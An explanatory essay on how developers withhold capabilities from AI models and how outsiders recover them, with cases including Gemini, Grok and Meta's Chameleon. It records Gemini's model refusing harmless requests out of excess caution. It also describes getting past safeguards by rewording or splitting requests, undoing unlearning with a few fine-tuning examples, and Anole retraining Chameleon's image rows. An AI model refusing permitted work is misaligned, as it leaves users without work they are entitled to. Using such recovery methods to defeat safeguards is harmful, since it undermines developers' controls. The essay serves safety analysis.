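# Removing capabilities from AI models before release, and recording removals so they can be reversed

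## What it means to remove a capability from a model

Capability removal means releasing an AI model without an ability it would otherwise have, such as generating images or answering detailed questions about dangerous viruses. The developer may leave the function out of its app, block the output, alter the model after training, or keep the relevant material out of the training data. How well these methods work depends above all on who holds the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can withhold a capability and restore it at will. Once the developer has published the model for anyone to download, removal only makes the capability harder to recover. How much harder depends heavily on the method. Some removals can be undone by brief further training on a handful of examples, while others have withstood much more training.

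### Weights, tokens and training

Today's language models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The *weights* are the numbers, learned in training, that set those strengths. Anyone who has the file of weights and some freely available software has a working copy of the model. Models take in and produce text as *tokens*, short chunks that are often a word or part of a word; some models turn images into tokens as well. To produce text, the network computes a score for every token that could come next, the software picks one, and the process repeats. Removing a capability is difficult because what the model can do is spread across billions of weights, and no part of the file is labeled "virology" or "French".

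A model's weights get their values in stages. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes *pretraining* as the stage that takes the most computing, in which the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Fine-tuning* comes afterwards and adapts the model to a task or a manner of answering by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of a model's core knowledge comes from pretraining. Once that knowledge is in the weights, developers find it hard to remove. Far more people can fine-tune a model than pretrain one, so outsiders usually restore a removed capability by fine-tuning.

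A *hosted model* stays on the developer's servers, and people reach it through an app or a programming interface. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model through the programming interface, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that these customers can sometimes override its safeguards. Even so, the developer keeps control of a hosted model. Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight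 model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Websites can take down an open-weight model, which stops many casual users from getting it, but the copies people have already downloaded remain.

### Capability and refusal

Suppose a hotel receptionist speaks French but has been told to use only English at the desk. A guest who asks for directions in French gets a polite apology. The receptionist can still speak French, and a guest who is charming or devious enough may get them to use some. A colleague who never studied French couldn't be talked into producing a sentence of it, but could learn to through lessons.

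A *capability* is something a language model can do when someone skillfully prompts it or trains it further, whether or not it does so by default. A *refusal* is a trained unwillingness to use a capability that the model still has. When a chatbot replies that it cannot help with a request, the user learns that it won't answer but can't tell whether it has the capability.

The definition of capability includes what a model "can do when someone trains it further", which for a large model is almost anything, given enough data and computing. Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that a defence can at most make this onerous. The absence of a capability is therefore a matter of degree, best measured by comparing the effort needed to bring it back with the effort needed to teach it to a model that never had it.

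In *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should separate capability control from *alignment*, which means getting a model to act in line with human intentions and values. Developers usually deal with dangerous capabilities as part of alignment, in the same round of training. But alignment depends on context, since an answer that suits a classroom may be unethical or illegal elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting a harmful request as a lesson. Capability control sets limits that hold in every context, so a model would not give practical guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, whoever asked and for whatever reason. Siddiqui and colleagues want developers to enforce such limits in the training data, in the weights, and in the system around the model, because each of these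 layers fails in its own way.

They also conjecture that most of the performance loss usually blamed on alignment comes from restricting capabilities. As evidence, they point out that models with safety training often refuse harmless requests. This fits the conjecture, but they offer no experiment that separates the two causes.

Siddiqui and colleagues' distinction between suppressing a capability and erasing it is more useful for anyone planning a removal. Filters are designed to suppress a capability, and training a model on examples of refusals, or on human ratings of its answers, also mostly suppresses it. Leaving material out of the training data is meant to erase the capability, as is *unlearning*, which changes the weights after training so that the model loses chosen knowledge or skills. But they cite growing evidence that traces of what was unlearned survive and can re-emerge.

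Siddiqui and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that a perfectly aligned model would keep its own dangerous capabilities in check, so separate limits would be redundant. They reply that attackers manipulate exactly this kind of context-sensitive judgement, so a firmer safeguard is also needed. The second objection is that knowledge in a large model is too diffuse and interconnected for anyone to remove the hazardous part without damaging general reasoning. They concede that perfect removal may be impossible, but argue that increasing the effort and resources an attack requires still reduces the threat from most realistic attackers, whose resources are limited. Although they define capability control as making a capability impossible to elicit, even for an adversary, here they defend the weaker aim of making it difficult, which is the only aim available for models with open weights.

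### Four depths of withholding

*Withholding* a capability means not offering it, whatever the method. A developer can do this at four levels, from the surface of the product down to the training data.

The shallowest way to remove a capability is to leave it out of the product. For example, the model can generate images, but the app has no button for requesting them. The developer can reverse this with a software update, and anyone who has the weights can reverse it by running the model in different software.

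One level down, the developer blocks the capability at the output. A separate program may screen requests and replies for forbidden content, or the software may exclude certain tokens, such as those for images, from the candidates, however highly the network scores them. Meta released its Chameleon models with image generation switched off. On a hosted model, such a block offers real protection, though users sometimes get past a filter by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps. With open weights, anyone running the model can leave the filter out. Tse and colleagues still favor shipping filters with open-weight models, because they prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated users.

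The developer can also weaken the capability in the model's weights, mildly through refusal training or more ambitiously through unlearning. Anyone with the weights can reverse either by fine-tuning. A late-2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reported that fewer than 100 examples could undo techniques meant to make open-weight models resist misuse. Tse and colleagues cite work in which as few as ten examples, unrelated to the removed subject, broke leading unlearning methods.

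In an experiment reported in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers trained models until their behaviour perfectly matched that of a reference model for ideal unlearning, but fine-tuning still easily restored the capability. One of the researchers explains in a later post, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, that most unlearning methods barely change the weights, so the structure that supports the capability remains and a little training reconnects it. Blocking or weakening a capability while leaving its basis in the weights is called *suppression*.

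The deepest form of removal is *data filtering*, in which the developer leaves material out of the training data so that the model never learns the capability. An outsider who wants to add the capability must supply the missing knowledge, which takes suitable data and longer training. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering prevents hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a similar figure for filtering text about biological hazards, and adds that researchers do not yet know which types of capability filtering works for.

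In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) compared models that had lost a subject by different methods. They gave each model the same small amount of training on the subject, about half a million tokens. This reversed most of the effect of unlearning, but models that had never seen the material, because it was filtered out of their training data, regained much less. Roland and colleagues describe their test as a model of a limited adversary, and they expect even filtered models to recover partially when the attacker has substantially more data or computing power.

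The advantage of filtering is not guaranteed either. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that removing information does not by itself ensure slow recovery. In their tests, the measured lead of a filtered model over an unfiltered one could disappear. A user can also get around filtering without any training, by pasting the missing information into the prompt or connecting the model to a search tool. Siddiqui and colleagues add that a capable model may piece together hazardous knowledge from harmless facts that filtering left in.

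### Recovery and restoration

*Recovery* means an outsider regaining a removed capability without the developer's help, and the *recovery cost* is the data, computing and skill this takes. *Restoration* means the developer, or someone it authorises, deliberately putting the capability back. The technical steps may be identical, but only restoration has the developer's permission, and the two parties usually have different resources to work with.

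Tse and colleagues sort outsiders into four groups: ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools and don't change the weights; skilled developers with a single powerful machine; professional teams able to retrain a whole model; and well-resourced actors with means comparable to the developer's. The largest open-weight models are fairly hard to tamper with, because even running one takes substantial computing power. But a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. At least for open weights, this weakens the reply that Siddiqui and colleagues give to their second objection, because making recovery too hard for nearly all attackers protects little if one of the remaining few is willing to share the result.

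Developers care about restoration because many capabilities are *dual-use*, meaning they have both beneficial and harmful uses. Knowledge of virology, for example, may help someone develop a vaccine or build a weapon. Roland and colleagues therefore propose *access control*, under which a developer confines such capabilities to trusted deployments with a legitimate need. Access control differs from Siddiqui and colleagues' absolute limits because it assumes that some people should have the capability. If nobody should ever have it, the developer has no need to restore it and can pick whichever method makes recovery hardest.

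The developer wants a removed capability to be easy for itself to restore and hard for everyone else to recover, but the common methods tend to make both easy or both hard. A product setting or an output filter takes almost no effort to reverse, and once the weights are public, outsiders can reverse it just as easily. Data filtering makes both restoration and recovery harder. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains that filtering produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. A company that wanted another version for a vetted biosecurity laboratory would therefore have to train a second model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

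Restoring a removed capability can be easier for the developer than for outsiders if the developer keeps something they lack, most simply a copy of the weights from before the removal. With that copy, the developer can reverse unlearning by loading a file, while an outsider has to train the model again, though that training is often brief. Removable modules, parts of the network trained to hold one kind of knowledge, are meant to make restoration easy for the developer and recovery hard for outsiders. Anthropic has not used them in any of its production models. Tse and colleagues also mention encrypting the weights so that running or modifying the model requires an authorised key, but this is an early idea that no one has demonstrated on a frontier model.

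If a developer restores a capability to an open-weight model by publishing the fuller weights, everyone gets that capability permanently, because the developer cannot withdraw published weights. To restore it only for chosen users, the developer has to keep the fuller version on servers it controls or trust every recipient not to share the file. A developer that keeps the weights private can still publish them later.

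## Deciding whether to withhold a capability

The developer of an open-weight model has to decide before release which capabilities to withhold. The developer of a hosted model can also withhold them later, though several companies have done so only after their product embarrassed them or hurt people. The decision depends on how much more harm people could do with the capability than without it, who would lose a legitimate use of it, whether the developer could undo the release, and whether a narrower restriction would be enough.

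### Marginal risk

*Marginal risk* is the extra harm that a release makes possible, beyond what people can already do with existing tools. A model that can explain how a virus enters a cell adds almost no risk, since textbooks explain it too. A model that could work out why a particular laboratory procedure keeps failing might add a good deal, because until now that would have taken an experienced colleague. Tse and colleagues write that an open-weight model adds minimal risk if it merely reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get.

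Estimating marginal risk requires measuring both the model and the best existing alternative. For an open-weight model, the developer has to measure the most dangerous version that an outsider could make, which means fine-tuning its own model for misuse before release. Tse and colleagues describe research in which evaluators did this for biology and cyberattacks, then compared the altered models with existing open and hosted ones. Testing the model only as shipped underestimates the risk, especially for larger models, because the gap between what a model will do with and without its safeguards widens as models grow. Tse and colleagues also find that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools, so a developer's claim that its release adds little risk is often a judgement rather than a measurement.

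The choice of baseline matters as much as the measurement. The fair comparison for a new open-weight model is with what an attacker can actually get out of the best hosted model. Suppose the two are equally good at finding software vulnerabilities. They would score the same on a benchmark, but the company behind the hosted model can block requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, and none of this hinders someone who has downloaded the open model's weights. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive evaluation, with outside audits, for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and only standardised tests and shared safety guidance for those that match them. The second recommendation seems lenient, given their argument that a capability becomes dangerous at a lower level once the weights are public.

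Tse and colleagues base their argument on four things a developer should judge together: the settings in which people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do at its most capable, and how much harm society can absorb. Publishing the weights makes the first two worse even if the capability stays the same. They give no scale for combining the four, so two careful assessors could reach different verdicts on the same model.

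A developer that always compares its model with the latest release can also accept a large increase in risk through a series of small ones. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 5 percent, none of them looks alarming, but together they raise it by 63 percent. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. Changes in the baseline can also favour release. Once a capability is available everywhere, withholding it protects hardly anyone, and the developer should reconsider whether the restriction's benefits still outweigh its drawbacks.

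### Lost uses and narrower restrictions

People who defend computer networks run open-weight models on their own machines to look for vulnerabilities and respond to incidents. A model without offensive cyber skills would be less useful to them. Some could use a hosted model instead, but organisations that are not allowed to send data off their premises could not. How much these users lose depends on what other tools they can get, so the marginal-risk comparison applies to benefits as well. A developer that defends a release by pointing to equivalent tools elsewhere must also accept that most users would lose little if it withheld the capability.

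A developer can limit access to a model without withholding it entirely. Tse and colleagues list releasing in stages, giving vetted researchers and auditors access first, approving individual downloads, and offering the model through a programming interface while the developer considers publishing the weights. OpenAI with GPT-2 and Z.AI with GLM-5.3 both held back the full weights at first. Tse and colleagues would suspend a release altogether only if the model crossed a "red line", their term for an unacceptable outcome in a field such as biological threats or cyberattacks.

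A developer can instead narrow what it removes. It might withhold all image generation, only images of people, or only images of identifiable people in sexual poses. Each narrower option preserves more legitimate uses but requires the model or a filter to recognise a finer distinction, and users will find requests that are misclassified.

### Tay and Galactica

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, an experimental chatbot that posted on Twitter. Users soon got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that the company's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised in a blog post on 25 March. Lee blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users and admitted that Microsoft had overlooked this kind of abuse, though it had prepared for many others. He also wrote that a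 company cannot predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, so it should proceed step by step.

Press reports traced some of the worst messages to a function that let users make Tay repeat whatever they typed. Removing that function would have been a narrow restriction with little loss to anyone, though it would not have stopped the messages Tay composed on its own. Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, launched in December 2016 and avoided politics and religion. Commentators assumed that Microsoft had learned this from Tay, but Lee had not promised such a restriction in his apology post, so the post alone does not confirm the connection.

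In November 2022, Meta put online a demo of Galactica, a language model for science trained on 48 million papers. The model produced plausible text that was often wrong. According to Vice, some of its citations named real authors but led to papers and code repositories that did not exist. The computer scientist Willie Agnew noted that searches for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, probably because of automated filters. A doctor or historian would have been unable to use Galactica for an ordinary question about AIDS, even though it still produced invented citations.

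Meta took down the Galactica demo on 17 November, within three days of launching it. In a statement reproduced in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), Meta thanked users for their feedback and announced a pause, but gave no reason. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) confirmed the next day that researchers could still get the models, so Meta had withdrawn only the easiest way of using Galactica.

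A year later Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, told VentureBeat (2023) that Meta had closed the Galactica demo to make sure people "were not misled into using it". She said that the public had expected a finished product, while Meta had meant to show a research project. Meta had probably misjudged those expectations, she said, and should have published a guide to responsible use, which it had since learned to do. Her account omits that Meta had helped raise those expectations by advertising Galactica as able to summarise literature, write encyclopedia articles and solve mathematical problems. Still, she has a point about expectations. Two weeks after the demo closed, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also stated falsehoods confidently but became one of the fastest-growing services ever. OpenAI had openly described this weakness in its announcement.

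At least one later release decision was a documented response to Galactica. In February 2023 Meta required researchers to fill in a form before they could download its next language model, Llama. When asked why, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, people "threw vitriol at our face". He cited the public reaction and didn't mention any measured harm. Within about a week, someone had posted a link to Llama's weights on the message board 4chan, so people could get them without filling in the form. Pineau also said that Meta had applied the lessons of Galactica to its next generation of models. Both spoke before Meta released Chameleon in 2024 with image generation switched off, and neither gave a reason for that choice. Attributing it to Galactica would therefore be an assumption.

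### Images of people in Gemini

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating images of people, three weeks after launching the image feature. Users had found that it produced historically inaccurate pictures. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained on Google's behalf that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people when a prompt didn't specify whom to show, such as a request for someone walking a dog, but had failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests.

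The first fault came from tuning meant to make the product work well for users worldwide, and the second was excessive caution. A developer that adds a restriction should therefore test whether the restriction itself causes damage, as the developer would test any other change to the model.

Google blocked every image of a person, including the great majority that nobody had complained about, and left the rest of image generation running. Such a coarse restriction is fairly easy to enforce, since a filter doesn't have to determine whether a picture is historically accurate or a request is offensive. The restriction lasted six months and affected everyone who wanted a picture with a person in it.

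Google began restoring the feature in late August 2024, along with a new image model, Imagen 3. In *New in Gemini*, Google offered images of people first to paying subscribers and business customers, in English, with other users and languages to follow. It said that it had improved its evaluation sets and its *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to provoke failures, but it published no results from those tests. The announcement did not mention the February pause, but SiliconANGLE (2024) made the connection and recalled Google's pledge to improve the feature significantly before reactivating it. Raghavan had also promised extensive testing before the return, so the record supports reading the new tests as a response to the failure. The record doesn't support the same reading of some limits, such as Google's continued refusal to generate photorealistic images of identifiable people,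 because Raghavan had said that Google tuned the feature to avoid depictions of real people before the pause.

### Image editing in Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could get its chatbot Grok, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs with a short written request. The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 Grok-generated images and found that over half showed people in "minimal attire", most of them women, and 2 percent appeared to show minors (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

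xAI first restricted who could use the feature. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that on 9 January 2026 the company limited Grok's image generation and editing to paying subscribers. This was meant to deter anonymous abuse, but subscribers could still make the same pictures. On 14 January X restricted the content too. Its safety team announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing images to show real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X also blocked users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only where such images are illegal. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and California's attorney general and the British media regulator Ofcom had opened investigations.

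The measures were narrower than Google's and did not fully work. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), relaying Reuters, reported that Grok still generated sexualised images of people on request, even when users said the people had not consented. A filter cannot determine from a photograph whether its subject has consented. X might have avoided that problem by blocking all edits to photographs of people until it had a filter that worked, but this would also have blocked many harmless edits.

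Vergnolle, who has studied X's legal duties, argues that the failure began before release. EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services each year. X has published three reports on these risks without assessing Grok in any of them, and in one it classed the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. She also cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. Her article is an opinion piece, but the omission of Grok is easy to check in the published reports.

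Official inquiries have been slow. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks regulation, records that Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January and decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction. Ofcom then scheduled an audit of X and Grok for February and March, using its own accounts. In October it narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints, and began to decide whether X had broken the law. The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December.

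On 2 December 2026, an EU ban took effect on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban may be a response to Grok, but the European Commission's announcement, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, does not name it. According to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, a provider may still sell a system that could produce such images if it has adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection. A developer can therefore keep general image editing and block only the forbidden use, provided that the block works.

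### Withholding for legal reasons

Developers sometimes withhold a capability for legal reasons, whether or not they think it is harmful. X did this when it blocked certain images only where they were illegal. Meta did it more broadly with Llama 3.2, a family of open-weight models released in September 2024. The two larger models accept images as well as text, but *Llama Herd Expands* notes that image processing was not available in the European Union. Two months earlier, Meta had told Axios that it would keep its upcoming multimodal models, which handle more than one kind of input, out of the EU because the regulatory environment there was unpredictable. Meta was objecting to legal uncertainty, and did not say that image understanding was dangerous or that a particular law forbade it.

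Meta withheld the capability through its licence, which barred people and companies based in the EU from using the image models themselves but let people there use products built on them. The weights were the same everywhere. A licence deters a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it doesn't technically prevent anyone from using the models.

Meta's restriction kept very little capability out of the EU. Meta had built the larger Llama 3.2 models by freezing an existing text model, Llama 3.1, and training new parts alongside it to handle images. They therefore responded to text exactly as Llama 3.1 did, and Llama 3.1 remained available in Europe. For images, European developers could use Qwen2-VL, an open-weight model of similar size that did better on several benchmarks. The restriction mainly reduced Meta's own legal exposure, so a marginal-risk assessment would not have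 helped Meta decide on it.

### Caution, power and research

The general case for caution is that publishing weights is irreversible. Lee's advice to learn from mistakes in public suited Tay, which Microsoft could switch off. The developer of an open-weight model may never hear of a mistake, because it cannot see how people use their copies. Even if it issues a corrected version, Tse and colleagues point out, products built on the old one improve only if their makers choose to update. However, waiting also deprives defenders of the capability, and it achieves little if a competitor publishes an equivalent model in the meantime.

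Critics of withholding object that it concentrates power. Their objection draws on benefits that Tse and colleagues attribute to open weights, which let small firms compete with large ones, let poorer regions adapt AI to their own languages and needs, and give more people a say in how the technology develops. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, publishes open-weight models and so benefits from this argument, though the framework also recommends holding some models back. The objection is strongest when a developer removes a capability from the public model but keeps it for itself and selected customers. That company then decides which laboratories may use an advanced biology model, for example, and may favour those that pay. If the developer instead filters the relevant material out of the training data and keeps no fuller version of the model, it gains no such advantage over the public, but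 legitimate users cannot apply for access to the capability.

The other objection is that withholding blocks research, since some work on how models function internally and how to align them requires the weights. This is a strong argument against keeping a whole model closed, but a weaker one against removing a single subject, because researchers can study most of a network's workings in a model without knowledge of virology. Removal does hinder people who study the dangerous capability and outsiders who want to check the developer's claims about it. They cannot judge from the reduced model how dangerous the original was. Giving vetted researchers access to the full version helps, but if the developer does the vetting, it chooses who checks its claims.

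Much of the disagreement is about whether defenders or attackers gain more from a capability. Tse and colleagues argue that open release can strengthen society's defences, but lowers overall risk only if those defences improve faster than the models and reach people before attackers use the same capability. These conditions may hold for some software vulnerabilities, which a defender with a good model can find and patch within days. They are much less likely to hold for a new pathogen, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best, so the case for withholding is stronger there.

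## Switching off an output: image generation in Meta's Chameleon

Meta's Chameleon models could read and produce both text and images, but the version whose weights Meta published in June 2024 produced only text. A month later, an outside research group published a modified copy that could generate images again and reported what the change had required. Chameleon is therefore a good test of how long a block on a single output lasts once the weights are public.

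### How Chameleon draws

Chameleon generates a picture the way it writes a sentence, one token after another, whereas many image generators start with random noise and refine the whole picture in steps. It needs a *codebook*, a fixed list of visual elements, and an *image tokeniser*, a separate network that translates pixels into codebook entries and back. *Chameleon*, Hugging Face's documentation for the version of the model in its software library, lists a codebook of 8,192 entries. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels takes 1,024 tokens in a 32 by 32 grid, so each token corresponds to a square 16 pixels wide.

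Each token is a choice among 8,192 entries, so it holds 13 bits of information (2^13 = 8,192). The tokens for a whole picture therefore hold only about 1.7 kilobytes, and the tokeniser has to supply the fine detail when it turns them back into pixels.

Image and text tokens share one vocabulary of 65,536 entries, one in eight of which is for images. The network scores every entry at each step, whether it is generating text or an image. *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) describes how, once Chameleon has produced its 1,024 image tokens, the tokeniser converts them into an ordinary image file such as a JPEG.

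The software that runs the network keeps text tokens and image tokens separate. A public demo of the modified model includes a copy of this software, Meta's inference code, though the copy may differ in places from the code Meta released. While the model is writing text, the software accepts only text tokens, a marker that ends the reply and a marker that opens an image. If the network picks the opening marker, the software accepts only image tokens for the next 1,024 tokens, then inserts the closing marker itself and returns to text.

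### Setting a score to minus infinity

To choose a token, the program first turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Any finite score, however low, gives a probability above zero. To *mask* a token, the program replaces its score with minus infinity before applying the formula. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, the token's probability is exactly zero. The token also adds nothing to the sum, so the probabilities of the other tokens rise and still add up to one.

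Suppose the only candidates are "cat" with a score of 2, "dog" with a score of 1, and the marker that opens a picture with a score of 3. Their probabilities are 24, 9 and 67 percent. With the marker masked, "cat" rises to 73 percent and "dog" to 27. "Cat" is still 2.7 times as likely as "dog", so the mask doesn't change the relative probabilities of the words. The reply may still read oddly, because the model might introduce a picture and then continue in text.

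Masking the opening marker is enough to stop Chameleon from generating images, because the program never accepts image tokens without that marker. Meta's code has an option to mask it.

Users of a hosted model cannot get around such a mask by rewording a request, as they can with a refusal or a filter, because the program applies the mask after the network has computed its scores.

The mask's weakness is that it blocks only image tokens. The model can still write a drawing as program code, for instance in the SVG format, which any web browser displays as a picture. In *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026), researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia treat image tokens and such code as two forms of the same thing, and they have trained a family of models to write charts, drawings and web pages as code. A developer worried about diagrams of weapons can't ignore this route, though one worried only about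 fake photographs probably can.

If Meta had only masked Chameleon's image output, anyone with the weights could have restored it by editing the program, without any training. The evidence suggests that Meta also changed the weights.

### What Meta changed

Meta (2024) announced on 18 June that it was releasing "key components" of two Chameleon models, with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters (individual weights), under a research-only licence. Meta had tuned these models for safety. They accepted text and images and answered in text. "At this time, we are not releasing the Chameleon image generation model," the company wrote. Its only stated reason was that risks remained despite its steps to develop the models responsibly. It didn't name the risks or say what would have to change before it released the rest. Tom's Guide's *Meta just dropped an open source GPT-4o style model* reported the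 same restriction and added only that Meta had deliberately raised the model's safety levels.

Meta's announcement describes Chameleon as a single architecture for text and images, although its wording also suggests a separate image generation model that the company could withhold. The tokeniser is a separate network, but image input requires it, and the copy of the inference code uses one file of tokeniser weights for both image input and output. By releasing image input, Meta probably released most of what image output requires.

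Meta's technical documents don't explain the change either. The model card for the smaller model doesn't mention that image output is missing, and says more details are "coming soon". The introduction to the code repository, which Ecosyste.ms' *chameleon* reproduces, lists the inference code, a viewer and a set of evaluation prompts, but doesn't mention the restriction.

The best evidence about the weights comes from *Fine-Tuning Token-Based Large Multimodal Models* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by members of the group that had got Chameleon to generate images again. Hu and colleagues examined the output layer, the last table of weights in the network. It has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the network computes a token's score by combining that row with its current internal state. In the released model, the rows for image tokens were clearly abnormal, "as if noise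 has been added". The model could still describe pictures well, so they inferred that the layers before the output layer were working properly.

If a token's row is noise, its score is meaningless. Someone who removed the mask on the released weights would presumably get a jumble of picture elements, though Hu and colleagues do not report trying it. Meta therefore appears to have withheld image generation in two ways, through software that produced only text and through damaged rows in the weights.

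Meta has not explained the rows. It may have overwritten them on purpose, which would take a few lines of code, or they may be a side effect of tuning the model to answer in text. The second explanation seems less likely, because such training would tend to lower the scores of all image tokens together, which would probably produce a fairly uniform shift instead of noise. Comparing the released rows with the originals might settle the question, but Meta has not published the originals. A removal record stating what Meta changed and how to reverse it would also have settled it.

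### Anole

Chern, Su and colleagues (2024) called their modified copy Anole. In *ANOLE*, they reasoned that Chameleon should still have the basis for generating images because it had seen them alongside text throughout its pretraining. They froze almost all of the 7-billion-parameter model and trained only the image-token rows of the output layer. They report that this took 5,859 images, fewer than 40 million trained parameters and about 30 minutes on eight Nvidia A100 chips.

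The parameter count agrees with the model's published dimensions. Each row of the output layer has 4,096 numbers, so 8,192 rows contain 33.6 million parameters, about half a percent of the model. (Hu and colleagues give a range of 8,194 rows, which probably includes the opening and closing markers and hardly changes the total.) Chameleon uses one table of weights to read tokens and another to score them, so training the second did not change how the model reads images. The training also left the rows for words unchanged, so in ordinary text the model scores every word exactly as it did before.

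The recovery took eight chips half an hour, or 4 chip-hours. Meta's May 2024 paper on Chameleon reports that pretraining the same model took about 856,000 chip-hours on A100s, more than 200,000 times as much. This comparison exaggerates how little compute the recovery took, because much of the pretraining went into abilities that Meta never withheld.

A fairer comparison is with the amount of training needed to teach image generation to a language model that never had it. Nvidia's *NL-Diffusion-Image* (2026) gives a rough figure. Nvidia took a language model of about 8 billion parameters, added image tokens with random starting values, and trained it on about 313 billion tokens of images and text. Anole's training images come to 6 million tokens at 1,024 tokens each, and Hu and colleagues write that the training went through them three times, for a total of 18 million. Nvidia used about 17,000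 times as many. The company was aiming for much better pictures, and a crude image generator would need less training, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Hu and colleagues later repeated the experiment with only four pictures, all of human faces. The resulting model generated images of camels, dogs, wine glasses and valleys. It could not have learned what a camel looks like from four human faces, so the knowledge must have been in the layers that the training left frozen. Whatever Meta did to the output rows had suppressed image generation without erasing it, a weakness that many unlearning methods share.

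Training these rows for longer improved the results only slightly. Hu and colleagues saw no noticeable improvement with 30,000 images. Another 100,000 improved some details, such as faces, but the model still left out things described in the prompt, such as a guitar in someone's hands. Their explanation is that the output layer can use what the rest of the network has learned but can add very little to it.

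Training all the weights on the original small set of images did worse at first: the model drew only stripes. After further work on the method, the group's model scored just over 0.39 on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right number, colours and positions. Hu and colleagues describe this as comparable to the version of Chameleon that Meta withheld. They don't report how much compute that result took, so the figure of 4 chip-hours applies only to the cruder recovery.

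The original Anole paper is weak evidence of image quality because its evaluation consists only of sample pictures and comments on them, with no benchmark or count of failures. It does establish that the model could generate images, and others have confirmed this. According to Align-Anything's *Chameleon Plus Fine-Tuning Pipeline*, a separate project got the same model to generate images using about 4,600 pictures. Hu and colleagues also applied their method to the larger Chameleon, which then scored roughly 10 percent higher on GenEval than the smaller one.

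Chern and colleagues warned that they had not trained Anole's image output to be safe, and asked users to be careful with it. If Meta had released image generation itself, it could have trained the model to refuse to generate certain pictures. Casual users would have kept those refusals, although determined users would have removed them by fine-tuning. Instead, anyone who wanted a Chameleon that could generate images got one without such training. A developer considering an easily reversed removal should take into account that the version outsiders restore may be less safe than the one the developer would have published.

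### Three descriptions and a licence

The public descriptions of the missing output don't agree. Meta's announcement refers to an image generation model that it is not releasing. Hugging Face's documentation describes an image generation module that "is not released yet", which suggests that it would be released later. Meta's *Chameleon Research License* (2024) forbids users "to enable functionality disabled by Meta". Meta's *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale* (2024), the version of the announcement for the general public, says that Chameleon can output any combination of text and images and doesn't mention the restriction.

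The wording matters for assessing the release's risk because a component missing from the download has to be rebuilt, while a disabled function only has to be enabled. The abnormal rows and the four-picture experiment fit the licence's description best. Someone who relied on the announcement or the documentation would have expected recovery to be much harder than it was.

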